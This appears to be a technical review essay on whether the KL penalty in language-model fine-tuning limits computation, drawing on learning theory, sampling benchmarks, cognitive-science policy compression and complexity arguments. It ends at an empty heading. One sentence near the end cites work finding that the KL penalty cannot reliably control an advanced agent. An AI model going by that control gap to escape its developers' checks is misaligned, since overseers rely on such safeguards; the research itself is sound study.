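The proof uses a problem much like the worked example. It has one prompt and one hidden output with a reward of 1, and the reference model nearly always produces a different output with a reward of 0. A learner with the strong oracle could try to guess parameters that make the hidden output likely, but this means finding a direction in d-dimensional space almost exactly, which takes a number of attempts exponential in d. Otherwise it can sample from the reference model until the hidden output appears. It could also submit outputs to the reward oracle one after another, but the theorem does not reduce the number of queries needed, which is at least an eighth of the number of possible outputs. For texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000,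 that is about 10^46 queries.

The formal theorem is somewhat weaker than the informal version. For rewards of at most 1, the number of calls is at least a constant times the smallest of exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)) and the allowed coverage coefficient. At β = 0.1 the second term is 148, so the theorem guarantees that some problems need on the order of 148 calls, while rejection sampling takes 957 draws in the worked example.

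Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, in which the amount of sampling grows in proportion to C. It first draws many pairs of outputs from the reference model and requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction it has not yet explored. The number of pairs it keeps is bounded, however many it draws. It then fits a reward model to the results, uses rejection sampling to draw outputs that the reward model scores highly, requests their rewards and refits. The number of reward queries does not depend on C, so the algorithm needs good coverage to limit its computation but not to limit the reward data it uses.

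However, the policy this algorithm returns consists of a reward model plus a rejection sampler, so even after training, each answer can take on the order of C more draws from the reference model. Foster and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm that requests rewards only for outputs of policies in the class can learn efficiently in both reward data and running time.

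Working token by token can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed. Suppose the right answer in the worked example were a sequence of ten tokens, each of which the reference model gets right half the time. The whole sequence would have a probability of about 0.001, so C would be close to 1,000, but each token's probability would need to at most double. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm in which the amount of sampling depends on this token-level ratio. It works backward from the last token and must be able to restart generation from any partial output. It also requires that policies of the assumed form, applied one token at a time, can represent the tilted optimum, which isn't true in general. The amount of sampling also grows steeply with other quantities, and they describe the result as a proof of concept.

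The bound leaves out most of what engineers would count as computation, because it counts a call to a small network the same as a call to a large one and ignores the work of fitting parameters. The strong oracle also samples from any policy in one call, which assumes that a learned distribution takes little computation to use and that all the difficulty is in finding the parameters. This fits the view that the computation is done in training, but it is an assumption of the model, not a result. The construction also has only one prompt, so it doesn't rule out savings from training on easier problems that helps with harder ones. A written solution in the training data would also avoid the search.

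### Measured costs of building a sampler

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how much training a network needs to produce outputs that the original model rarely produces. The target distribution is the original model's distribution restricted to outputs that show a chosen behavior, such as profanity or a mention of goblins. This is the limit of the tilted optimum as β goes to zero, when the reward is 1 for the behavior and 0 otherwise.

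Xun and colleagues drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, which gave them exact samples from each target distribution. They used these to build 21 tasks, in which the behavior's original probability ranges from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. A method may use the model and a program that checks for the behavior. It must build a sampler that shows the behavior at least 10% of the time and uses at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. The compute used to build the sampler is measured in inferences, where generating a response, computing a response's probability and running a training pass on a response each count as one. They judged each sampler by its KL divergence from the target in both directions.

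Methods that use little compute, such as writing a system prompt that asks for the behavior, improved little beyond about 100,000 inferences and stayed far from the target. Fine-tuning on true samples of the behavior kept improving, but it took about a million inferences to catch up with them. Several other methods train on samples from the partly trained model, which should show the behavior more and more often. Ortega's procedure uses the same idea but was not in the comparison. Almost none of these other methods beat plain fine-tuning with the same amount of compute. Their worst results came mostly from failed runs on the rarest behaviors, which gave them few examples to learn from.

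The table compares three samplers on a task where the prompt is a question about what "get sandbagged" means and the aim is to find responses containing profanity. The original model uses profanity in about one response in 17,800.

| Method | Inferences to build | KL from target to sampler (nats, capped at 50) | KL from sampler to target (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on true samples | 3.7 million | 3.1 | 4.3 |
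| Choosing among system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Adding a steering vector to the network's activations | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

Rejection sampling from the original model would have produced about 208 exact samples with 3.7 million inferences. The fine-tuned sampler therefore saves compute only for someone who wants more than about 208 samples, and its samples are only approximate. At a KL divergence of 3.1 nats, it gives a typical sample from the target about 22 times less probability than the target does.

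The network learned more than a list of examples. Xun and colleagues scored a sampler that only replayed the training examples, and it reached the cap of 50 nats because none of the held-out samples were among them. So training can store a reusable approximation of a rare distribution, but the developer still has to search for the examples. These results come from a small model with a yes-or-no signal. The benchmark excludes methods that need a score for how close a response came to the behavior, and such a score could make the search much shorter. For two behaviors in longer responses, which a language model had to judge, fine-tuning was not yet effective within the budget.

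### Accessible support

How hard it is to find the first success depends on how much sampling a developer can do. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) use this to distinguish two effects of training. Because a language model gives nearly every text some positive probability, they ask whether the model can produce a behavior within finite budgets for sampling, search, optimization and divergence from the reference model, rather than whether it can produce the behavior at all. The behaviors it can produce within these budgets make up its accessible support. Training that makes these behaviors more frequent is capability elicitation, and training that adds new behaviors to the accessible support is capability creation.

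They describe four regimes. In the first, the model already shows the behavior reliably and training stabilizes it. In the second, the behavior is rare but appears in repeated sampling, and training can produce large benchmark gains that are easy to mistake for a new ability. In the third, the behavior requires a series of improbable steps, so reaching it takes search, planning or tools. In the fourth, the behavior has effectively no probability under the original model, so reweighting cannot explain how a model comes to show it.

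In the worked example, 100 draws have a 10% chance of including a right answer and 3,000 draws have a 95% chance, so the same answer is mostly out of reach with 100 draws and accessible with 3,000. Li and Liu accept this and present accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to measure it. Their position fits the view that training does the computation that search would otherwise require, since elicitation turns an output that a search could have found into one that the model gives at once. But the boundary of accessible support depends on the number of draws, so it can't be used to determine how much computation any particular training run takes.

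### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Training can also take far more computation than the search it replaces. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm from which widely used methods such as PPO and GRPO derive. They constructed problems in which the original model gives a best output at least one time in six, so best-of-N sampling would find one after a handful of draws. On these problems, even with exact gradients, the number of steps REINFORCE needs grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward.

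The paper calls the cause coverage collapse. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each output has its own adjustable score, and a training step changes that score in proportion to the output's current probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The score of a common output with a good reward can therefore rise faster than that of a rare output with the best reward. The average reward rises while the best output's probability falls, eventually to an exponentially small value. Its score then hardly changes with each step, and progress stalls.

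A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent collapse. The penalty has to be weak, because a strong one would put the optimum too far from the best reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after it has collapsed. The worked example is safe from collapse because its average reward equals the probability of a right answer, so the two can't move in opposite directions.

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyze is to reset the reference model. Training starts with a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. After a while the current policy becomes the new reference, and training continues from there. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after t rounds is

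π_t(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(tηr(y)),

where π_base is the original model and 1/η is the penalty weight in each round. This is the path that Ortega's procedure would follow with exact fine-tuning and α = η.

They prove that the method still works when each round is only approximately right, provided the errors are small enough. For the worked example with ten rounds, their condition allows a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ nats per round. The condition is sufficient and may be much stricter than necessary, but a batch of 100 samples could not come close to meeting it. For policies of the same linear form Foster and colleagues use, a simplified version of PPO with resets needs a number of samples proportional to the average number of draws the original model takes to give a best output. Resets therefore prevent exponentially wasteful training, but they don't remove the sampling that the original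 search requires.

When training runs in rounds, the penalty weight controls only how far the model moves in each round. The model's total distance from the original also depends on the number of rounds.

### Stopping early and penalizing more

In some cases, a smaller training budget is equivalent to a larger penalty. In the worked example, the policy that is right half the time is the exact optimum for β = 0.145, as long as the wrong answers keep their original proportions. With exact reference resets, stopping after t rounds gives the optimum for β = 1/(tη).

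Ordinary gradient training does not generally follow this path. In one example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. One step of the simple algorithm above, with a learning rate of 1 and no penalty, raises the average reward from 0.740 to 0.748 but lowers the best output's probability from 0.1000 to 0.0992. The tilted optimum with the same average reward has a β of about 7.7 and gives the best output a probability of 0.1034.

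The stopped policy makes the highest-reward output slightly less likely than it was under the reference model. Tilting can never do this, so no penalty weight reproduces the stopped policy. The difference is tiny here, and further training would reverse it. In the problems that Huang and colleagues construct, the probability of the best output falls nearly to zero, and a developer who stopped training at that point would have a policy quite unlike any tilted optimum. So a policy can be boundedly rational in the sense that its training budget was limited without being boundedly rational in the formula's sense.

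### The penalty weight and the amount of data

The penalty weight β affects how many samples a learner needs. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best penalized reward after a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε). Earlier analyses gave 1/ε². The penalty helps because it makes the objective curve around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards leads to a much smaller loss in penalized reward.

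Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact rate for problems with many steps. With K combinations of state and action and an effective horizon of H steps, the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors and for sufficiently small ε,

K·H³ / (ε · max{ε, β}),

and no algorithm can do better. At ε = 0.01, penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01 require the same number of samples, while a weight of 0.1 requires a tenth as many. A sufficiently heavy penalty removes the need for data altogether, since the reference model is then already within ε of the optimum. In the worked example, raising β to 1 leaves the reference model only 0.0007 short of the best penalized reward.

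These results measure success against the penalized optimum, which moves closer to the reference model as β grows. They don't imply that a heavier penalty helps a model learn to answer correctly, and it didn't help in the experiment by Jia and colleagues.

The data requirement also depends little on the distance between the policy and the reference model. Liu assumes that the learner can request an observation for any state and action, so the upper bound holds even if the reference model gives the best action an arbitrarily small probability. Zhao and colleagues also need no coverage condition, but Foster and colleagues point out that the algorithm is not efficient in the number of sampling calls. The amount of work depends on coverage if the learner must find good outputs by sampling, but on β if it can request any observation, so two training runs can end at the same KL divergence after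 very different amounts of work.

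## The view that the penalty limits what the policy stores about its input

Cognitive scientists use almost the same formula in a theory called policy compression, where the limited resource is a decision-maker's capacity to let its choices depend on the situation, rather than search. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of a doctor who could tailor every treatment to the patient but often prescribes something that works reasonably well for most people. Tailoring gets better results, but the doctor has to take in more about each patient and remember which treatment suits whom. This limit on capacity applies to the learned policy, however long the learning took.

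### Policy complexity and its optimum

Write x for the situation (for a language model, the prompt), p(x) for how often it occurs, and

m(y) = Σ p(x) · π(y|x)

for the policy's average behavior, which is how often it produces each output across all situations. Policy complexity is the mutual information between situation and output:

I = Σ p(x) · KL( π(·|x) ‖ m ).

The mutual information I between situation and output is zero if the policy behaves the same way in every situation, and it is largest when each situation has its own output. Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, describe it as the amount of memory needed to specify a policy. In their account, the decision-maker maximizes average reward while keeping I within its capacity, which is the same as maximizing E[r] − β · I at a suitable penalty weight β.

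The reference distribution m depends on the policy, so the earlier solution doesn't apply directly. But for any fixed distribution q over outputs,

Σ p(x) · KL( π(·|x) ‖ q ) = I + KL( m ‖ q ).

The last term is zero only when q equals m, so the policy's own average is the cheapest reference it could have, as Leibfried and Braun (2016) explain in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*. This means we can treat q as a second thing to optimize. With q fixed, each situation is an ordinary KL-penalized problem, and its solution is the tilted optimum with q as the reference. With the policy fixed, the best q is m. At the overall optimum both conditions hold:

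π*(y|x) = m*(y) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where m* is the average of π* over situations. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from which Ortega's fine-tuning procedure takes its name, finds this policy by alternating between the two steps. It converges to the best solution if the initial q gives every output some probability.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

In language-model training, the reference model is fixed and its outputs already depend on the prompt. Suppose two prompts are equally common, the right answer is A for one and B for the other, and the reference model answers each correctly 90% of the time. The table compares the two penalties for four policies.

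| Policy | Right answers | Average KL from reference (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference model | 90% | 0 | 0.368 |
| Always right | 100% | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| A or B at random | 50% | 0.511 | 0 |
| Always A | 50% | 1.204 | 0 |

The two penalties rank "always right" and "always A" in opposite orders. The penalty measured from the reference model is more than ten times as large for "always A", which ignores the prompt, as for "always right", which follows it perfectly. The mutual information penalty is zero for "always A", and "always right" has the largest of any policy in the table.

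The optimal policies also differ. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and β = 1, the KL-penalized optimum is right 96% of the time. The optimum under the mutual-information penalty is right only 73% of the time, which is worse than the reference model. If the first prompt becomes four times as common as the second, the KL-penalized optimum doesn't change, because each prompt is a separate problem. But the mutual-information optimum now always answers A, because the rarer prompt no longer occurs often enough for the reward from telling the two apart to outweigh the penalty.

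The penalties also differ on the worked example from the first section, in which the reference model solves a single problem one time in a thousand. With only one problem, the output can't carry any information about which problem it was, so every policy has a complexity of zero, including the tilted optimum that is 6.43 nats from the reference model. Policy compression doesn't count the search for a good output. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, treat that search as subject to a separate limit. They point out that the standard theory assumes the decision-maker knows every available action, and they also limit how many actions it considers.

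### Experiments on response time

Policy complexity is defined without reference to time, so predicting response time from it requires the further assumption that memory represents the situation as a string of bits, which people read at a constant rate until they know what to do. An efficient code needs about as many bits on average as the policy's complexity, so response time should increase linearly with complexity.

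Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested the theory on 200 people recruited online. In three tasks, people saw one of three images at a time and learned from feedback which of three keys to press. Two of the tasks tested whether people favor keys they use often. In one, a single key was right for all three images, and two of the images also had a second key that was just as likely to be rewarded. People preferred the shared key, with effects of 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations for the two images. In the other, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others, and people favored its key when they made mistakes on the rarer images. These effects were smaller, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations.

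In the remaining task, the time allowed was cut from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and average reward by 0.49. Two of the images had the same correct key. As predicted, under time pressure people pressed that key more often for the third image, where it was wrong, while their errors on the other two images did not change significantly. In all three tasks, people with more complex policies took longer to respond, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. Two comparison models with no penalty on complexity predicted a negative correlation.

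These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who takes more care will respond more slowly and also match keys to images more accurately, which raises measured complexity whatever the mechanism. The deadline result shows that less time leads to simpler policies, but it does not show that people need the extra time to read a complex policy. Lai and Gershman also acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of time pressure on learning a policy from its effect on using one.

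Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, varied the pause between trials instead. To earn the most reward per minute, a person should answer hastily when the next trial starts at once, and take more care when a long pause uses up most of the time anyway. Among 198 people given pauses of 0, 0.5 and 2 seconds, both complexity and response time rose with the length of the pause. In a second experiment, 99 people learned sets of two, four or six images, and both measures rose with set size. A standard model of response times, in which evidence for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold, reproduced the rise in complexity but not the relation between response time and set size.

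People seem to simplify their policies for reasons other than saving time. Liu, Gershman and Bari analyzed four experiments, with 97, 99, 153 and 119 people. In one, every trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds, so people gained nothing by answering quickly, but they still used simpler policies when a right answer paid at most 0.025 cents than when it paid up to 2.5 cents. Across the four experiments, people's policies were generally simpler than the ones that would have earned the most per second.

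In all four, the best-fitting model penalized each additional bit more than the last. The penalized objective weights every bit equally, so if this result holds up, the usual formula is only an approximation for people. The modeling was not part of the preregistered analysis. For the low-pay condition, the model also needed the assumption that people value being right for its own sake. Without it, the model predicted that they would ignore the images completely.

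Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, note that people also respond more slowly when their choice in a given situation is less certain. Policy complexity does not measure this uncertainty. "Always A" and "A or B at random" both have zero complexity in the table above, yet the random policy requires keeping two answers available. They propose adding a penalty of η times the policy's average entropy within each situation, with η between 0 and 1. The new optimum raises the old one's probabilities to the power 1/(1 − η) and rescales them, with m* recomputed to match, so choices become more definite. They have not fitted this model to human data, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm's guarantee no longer applies to it.

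Practice further complicates the link between information and response time, because even in people a well-practiced response can carry more information about the situation and take less time. Lai and Gershman report that in some conditions people's policies became more complex as they learned, while their responses kept getting faster. They added an entropy term to their model of response times partly for this reason.

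### Information limits in artificial networks

Leibfried and Braun made an early attempt to apply the theory to multilayer networks. They trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits, and treated each network as a decision-maker whose situation is the image and whose action is one of the ten digits. During training, they used a running average of the network's output probabilities as m and penalized outputs that departed from it. Their setting is equivalent to β = 0.25 with the log-probability of the correct digit as the reward.

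The networks had two hidden layers with between 529 and 4,096 units each. Test error fell from 1.23% for the smallest to 1.11% for the largest. A second version, which put a separate information limit on every neuron, reached 1.26% at the largest size, compared with 1.43% for training without a penalty. These results were competitive with dropout, which randomly disables units during training and had reported errors of 1.28% and 1.01% in earlier work. The researchers had chosen β by checking small networks against the test set, which may slightly favor their methods in the comparison. They interpreted bounded rationality in a network as regularization, a constraint on training that reduces overfitting, and measured accuracy rather than running time.

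A more recent model includes time explicitly. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, added the mutual-information penalty to SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state. Their agents crossed small grids with holes or a cliff to avoid. They defined the reaction time in a state x as

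RT(x) = RT₀ + c · KL( π(·|x) ‖ m ),

and set the constants arbitrarily, to 0.001 and 1. As the penalty weight rose from 0 to 5, policies became simpler, returns fell and reaction times became shorter, except in dangerous places such as the squares beside a hole. In a test with a sequence of 20 different maps, agents with a heavier penalty lost less performance when the map changed but ended up with lower returns on each map.

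The effect on adaptation is a finding about the agents' behavior. The reaction times are calculated from the policy with the formula, not measured. In every square, the algorithm looks up four action values and turns them into probabilities with the same calculation, so its running time does not depend on the KL divergence. Wu and Sims present the model as a framework and have not yet fitted it to human data.

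### From people to networks

The prediction about response time depends on memory being read bit by bit, with the reading stopping early when the code is short. An ordinary forward pass instead carries out the same multiplications for every input, so a network that ignores its prompt takes as long per token as a network of the same design whose answers depend on every word. The prediction could hold for a machine that stopped computing once its answer was settled, but the penalty alone does not make a network stop early.

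Leibfried and Braun used the same β to train their smallest network, which has about 0.7 million weights, and their largest, which has about 20 million. The largest does nearly 29 times as many multiplications per image, but the mutual information between image and digit has the same ceiling in both, log 10 or 2.30 nats, because there are only ten digits to choose from.

Lai and Gershman themselves draw a similar distinction. They separate policy complexity from statistical complexity, which concerns how much data a learner must see before it has a good policy, and from computational complexity, which counts the steps an algorithm takes. An agent that plans with a model of its environment performs more operations than one that relies on stored action values, but its policy need not be more complex.

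Mutual information is also a poor measure of the memory that a policy occupies. It measures how much information about the current input reaches the output on average. Suppose a policy answers yes or no to a million equally common prompts, and each answer is correct for half of them. If the policy always answers correctly, the mutual information between prompt and answer is one bit. A short program can store the whole policy if the right answer depends only on whether the prompt contains an even number of letters, but storing the policy takes about a million bits if the right answers were assigned by coin tosses. The mutual information is the same in both cases, so "the memory needed to specify a policy" is a misleading description of it.

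The gap is just as wide in the digit classifiers. The largest network takes up about 80 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, but its choice of digit carries at most 3.3 bits of information about the image. A penalty heavy enough to make the network ignore its input would reduce that information to zero. The weights would still take up 80 megabytes, although a list of ten probabilities could then replace the network.

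## The view that the penalty is a prior and limits no computation

The views described so far all connect the KL term to a scarcity of search, training or capacity. Korbak and colleagues derive the same term without assuming any scarcity. In their account, the reference model is a prior, the reward acts as evidence, and training approximates the posterior. They don't discuss whether the penalty limits computation, so the claim that it doesn't needs a separate argument.

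### The penalty as part of Bayes' rule

The derivation treats the reward as information about an imagined event. Call the event O, for "this output is good", and let its probability given an output y be

p(O|y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β ).

O is certain given the best outputs and less likely given worse ones. By Bayes' rule, the tilted optimum is the probability of an output given O, π_ref(y) · p(O|y) / p(O). *Agentic Monte Carlo* describes this equivalence as a known result in control as inference, a field that treats choosing an action as inferring what a successful agent would do.

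The penalty enters when a network has to approximate the posterior. For any policy π,

log p(O) ≥ ( J(π) − r_max ) / β,

and the two sides are equal only at the tilted optimum. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound, and raising it is the usual way to fit an approximate posterior. In the worked example p(O) is 0.001045, and its logarithm is −6.86. For the policy that is right half the time, the bound is −7.76. The gap of 0.90 nats is that policy's divergence from the posterior.

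The rejection sampler in the same example accepts a draw with probability 0.001045, so the Bayesian and deliberation readings give the same numbers. Ortega and colleagues interpret the inverse, 957, as the expected number of draws in a search, whereas a Bayesian interprets 0.001045 as the probability of the evidence under the prior. That probability implies a running time only if someone chooses rejection sampling as the method of inference. Bayesian inference can still take a great deal of computation, but the objective doesn't include it.

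Korbak and colleagues also argue that reward maximization is the wrong way to think about this kind of training. One can write J as an ordinary average reward by replacing r(y) with

r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − β log π(y).

But this new reward depends on the policy in training, and nothing in reinforcement learning explains why anyone would choose it. They also cite results showing that maximizing reward alone produces degenerate text, and that Generative Distributional Control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as KL-penalized training. This method defines a target distribution and minimizes a KL divergence from the target to the policy, the reverse of the usual direction. They conclude that matching a target distribution accounts for the success of KL-penalized training.

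A developer can train a model toward the penalized optimum without computing the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, analyzes a procedure that samples outputs from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and fine-tunes on the weighted samples. The loss contains no KL(π‖π_ref) term, but its ideal solution is the penalized optimum. In experiments on Qwen3 models with matched budgets, the procedure performed on par with standard baselines. Like Ortega's fine-tuning procedure, though, it can't train the model on a correct answer that is missing from its samples.

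The Bayesian vocabulary is a little loose. A likelihood is the probability of an observation, and exp(r/β) isn't the probability of anything observed. Fan therefore calls it a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalized Bayes update. An ordinary update also has no equivalent of β, which the developer picks. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little help in choosing such settings. It also doesn't explain an earlier experimental finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

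### What people want the penalty for

In a forum discussion of a blog version of the paper, one participant accepted the distinction between choosing a target and approximating it, but justified the penalty differently. The participant thought that the best policy is often deterministic, because a model should give whichever answer looks best, and that developers who want variety should reward it. On this view, staying close to the original distribution is a useful hack that keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

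Another participant disagreed, arguing that human feedback on hard questions, such as whether a statement is true, may never become reliable, and that a model that stays close to existing text has fewer chances to exploit errors in that feedback. The penalty also lets a developer interpret training as extracting a conditional distribution from a predictor. A defender of the Bayesian account added that web text already contains a good deal of human knowledge and values, so the reward model only has to be accurate on text that resembles it. The same person thought much of the disagreement came from whether people want a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

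None of these reasons involves saving computation. In a related thread, someone described the KL term as a budget for changing the reference model's probabilities, rather than a budget for computation.

Developers' practice is also consistent with this view. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models, which learn from automatically checked answers, often dropped the penalty to improve learning. Regularization is returning with large-scale tool use, but it now limits drift from the distribution that produced the training samples. How well the penalty works as a safeguard also depends heavily on its reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty cannot be relied on to control an advanced agent when the reference is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do.

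### Two kinds of free energy

Physicists use "free energy" for an energy term combined with an entropy term, and the name is now also used for other objectives of the same form. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish two ideas that share the name. Both ideas apply to J.

One kind of free energy, called free energy from constraints, comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the least committed distribution that fits what one knows. For example, suppose a large number of dice average 2 dots instead of the usual 3.5. The great majority of the ways this could happen have nearly the same proportions, with about 48% ones and 2% sixes. Among all distributions with that average, these proportions minimize the KL divergence from a fair die. Theories of bounded rationality use the same mathematics but replace the number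 of dots with utility and the divergence with the resources used to decide.

Rolling dice involves no deliberation. The KL divergence here, 0.42 nats, measures how surprising the result is. The chance that N fair dice average 2 or less shrinks roughly as exp(−0.42·N). Interpreting this divergence as the effort of deciding requires an additional account of an agent, such as the search model of Ortega and colleagues.

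The other idea is variational free energy, which measures how badly a distribution fits a function whose values don't add up to one. If φ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), the variational free energy of a policy is

F(π‖φ) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / φ(y) ) = −J(π)/β.

Minimizing F is therefore the same as maximizing J. F is lowest when π equals φ divided by its sum, Z, so minimizing F normalizes φ without computing Z directly. This involves no trade-off, because the target is fixed in advance and F only measures error.

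Replacing the divergence distinguishes the two ideas. If the KL term is a penalty, a different penalty leads to a different best policy. In the worked example, the χ² penalty that Huang, Block and colleagues prefer lowers the best policy's probability of a right answer from 0.957 to 0.011. If F is a measure of error, any other measure with its minimum at the same target would do, and the best policy still gives a right answer with probability 0.957. Generative Distributional Control replaces the divergence in this second way.

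Training with the KL penalty cannot show whether the penalty limits computation or is only a prior, because the objective and the optimum are the same under both views. That question has to be settled by examining what the penalty measures.

### Same outputs, same penalty

Two networks with the same output probabilities have the same penalty, whatever happens inside them. This alone doesn't prove that KL divergence and computation are unrelated, but three constructions show that policies far from the reference model don't always take more computation than closer ones, when each is run by the most efficient possible program.

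A policy can have a large divergence from the reference model while doing very little computation. Suppose the reference model produces strings of 100 random bits, and the reward is 1 for the string of all zeros and 0 otherwise. A policy that always outputs zeros has a divergence of 100 × log 2, or 69.3 nats. A rejection sampler would need 2^100 draws on average, about 1.3 × 10^30, to produce that string. At β = 0.01, the tilted optimum produces the all-zeros string all but about one time in 20 trillion, so the objective favors this policy.

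A program that prints 100 zeros needs no search and no random numbers, so it does less work than the reference model, which has to generate random bits. An agent that searched in stages, checking each bit separately, would need far fewer draws for the same divergence, 200 on average.

One might object that the program's author already knew the answer. Finding a random, hidden string from yes-or-no rewards would take an astronomical number of tries. But once someone had found it, a network could store it in 100 bits and produce it as easily as the zeros. The divergence is therefore relevant to the search for a hidden string, but not to the work of producing it afterwards.

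**A small divergence can require hard computation.** A logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. For example, "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever A is true. Checking an assignment is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and no known method decides satisfiability quickly for every formula.

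Suppose a reference model is asked whether a formula is satisfiable and answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and training rewards right answers. A policy that is always right has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model, however many variables the formula has. Its policy complexity, in the sense of Gershman and Lai, is also at most 0.69 nats. A rejection sampler that can query the reward needs only two draws on average. But the reward for a bare "yes" or "no" depends on whether the formula is satisfiable, so computing the reward requires solving the whole problem.

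*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) relates trained networks to a complexity class called P/poly. This class contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with a polynomial amount of stored advice for each input length. (Polynomial here means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.) A network's parameters are such advice, and the definition doesn't limit the training used to find them. If networks of polynomial size and running time correctly determined whether every formula is satisfiable, satisfiability would be in P/poly, and so would all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

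This argument assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists accept it, partly because the polynomial hierarchy would otherwise collapse to its second level. If the assumption holds, polynomial-size networks must fail on some formulas once the formulas are long enough. A penalty weight of 0.1 doesn't avoid the problem, because the tilted optimum is then right 99.995% of the time on each formula, and computing its two probabilities and picking the larger would always give the right answer.

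The result does not establish anything about formulas of a particular length, and a network could be right about most formulas and still fail on some. As Lin and colleagues point out, exponential storage would also allow fast answers, since a table could hold the answer for every input. For 100-bit inputs, the table would have about 10^30 entries.

A simpler comparison needs no unproved assumption. A policy that answers "yes" to every formula also has a divergence of 0.69 nats, the same as the policy that is always right. Both policies therefore receive the same penalty, and only the reward distinguishes them.

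A network can do any amount of computation beyond that of its reference network and still have zero KL divergence from it, as long as the two give the same output probabilities. For example, one could build the larger network by adding layers to the reference network whose results the final layer ignores.

This example is deliberately wasteful, and someone who thinks the penalty limits computation could reasonably insist on considering the most efficient program for each policy. That wouldn't affect the other two constructions, and a different reference model restores this one. Suppose the reference model already answers satisfiability questions correctly 99% of the time on every formula. A policy that copies it has no penalty but must do all the same computation. A policy that guesses at random avoids that computation but has a divergence of 1.61 nats, so the penalty favors the harder computation.

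| Reference model | Policy | KL from reference (nats) | Expected draws | Work without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random bits | Always zeros | 69.3 | 1.3 × 10^30 | Printing a constant |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | Always "yes" | 0.69 | 2 | Printing a constant |
| "Yes" or "no" at random | Always right about satisfiability | 0.69 | 2, with a reward that can be queried | More than polynomial, if NP is not in P/poly |
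| Any network | Same probabilities from a larger network | 0 | 1 | As much as the builder adds |

### Targets that networks cannot reach

The difficulty with satisfiability questions also affects ordinary constraints on text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study a reference model restricted to outputs that pass a test, which is the limit of the tilted optimum as β approaches zero. They prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are a polynomial-time reference model and a quick test for which no polynomial-time token-by-token model has exactly the restricted distribution. Their reference model writes a hard problem followed by a guess at its solution, and the test checks the guess. A network with the restricted distribution would have to determine, after writing the problem, whether any solution exists.

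The theorem concerns exact matches, and the paper also reports training useful approximations. For a similar target, Lin and colleagues prove a result that covers approximations too. They show that if NP is not contained in P/poly, no polynomial-size network can approximate all the next-symbol probabilities to within a constant factor. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) also distinguishes computing the next token, which can be efficient, from conditioning on a property of the whole text, which can still be hard.

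How hard a distribution is to sample can depend on the order of the steps. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which each document states a number and then its two prime factors. A program can write such documents quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A language model that writes one token at a time has to state the number first and then factor it. If no polynomial-time algorithm can factor products of two large random primes more than 1% of the time, as the paper assumes, then for long enough documents the output of any polynomial-time language model of this kind has almost no overlap with the target distribution. The target's divergence from a reference model is the same for both procedures, even though only the first is feasible under this assumption.

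### The deliberation theorists' reply

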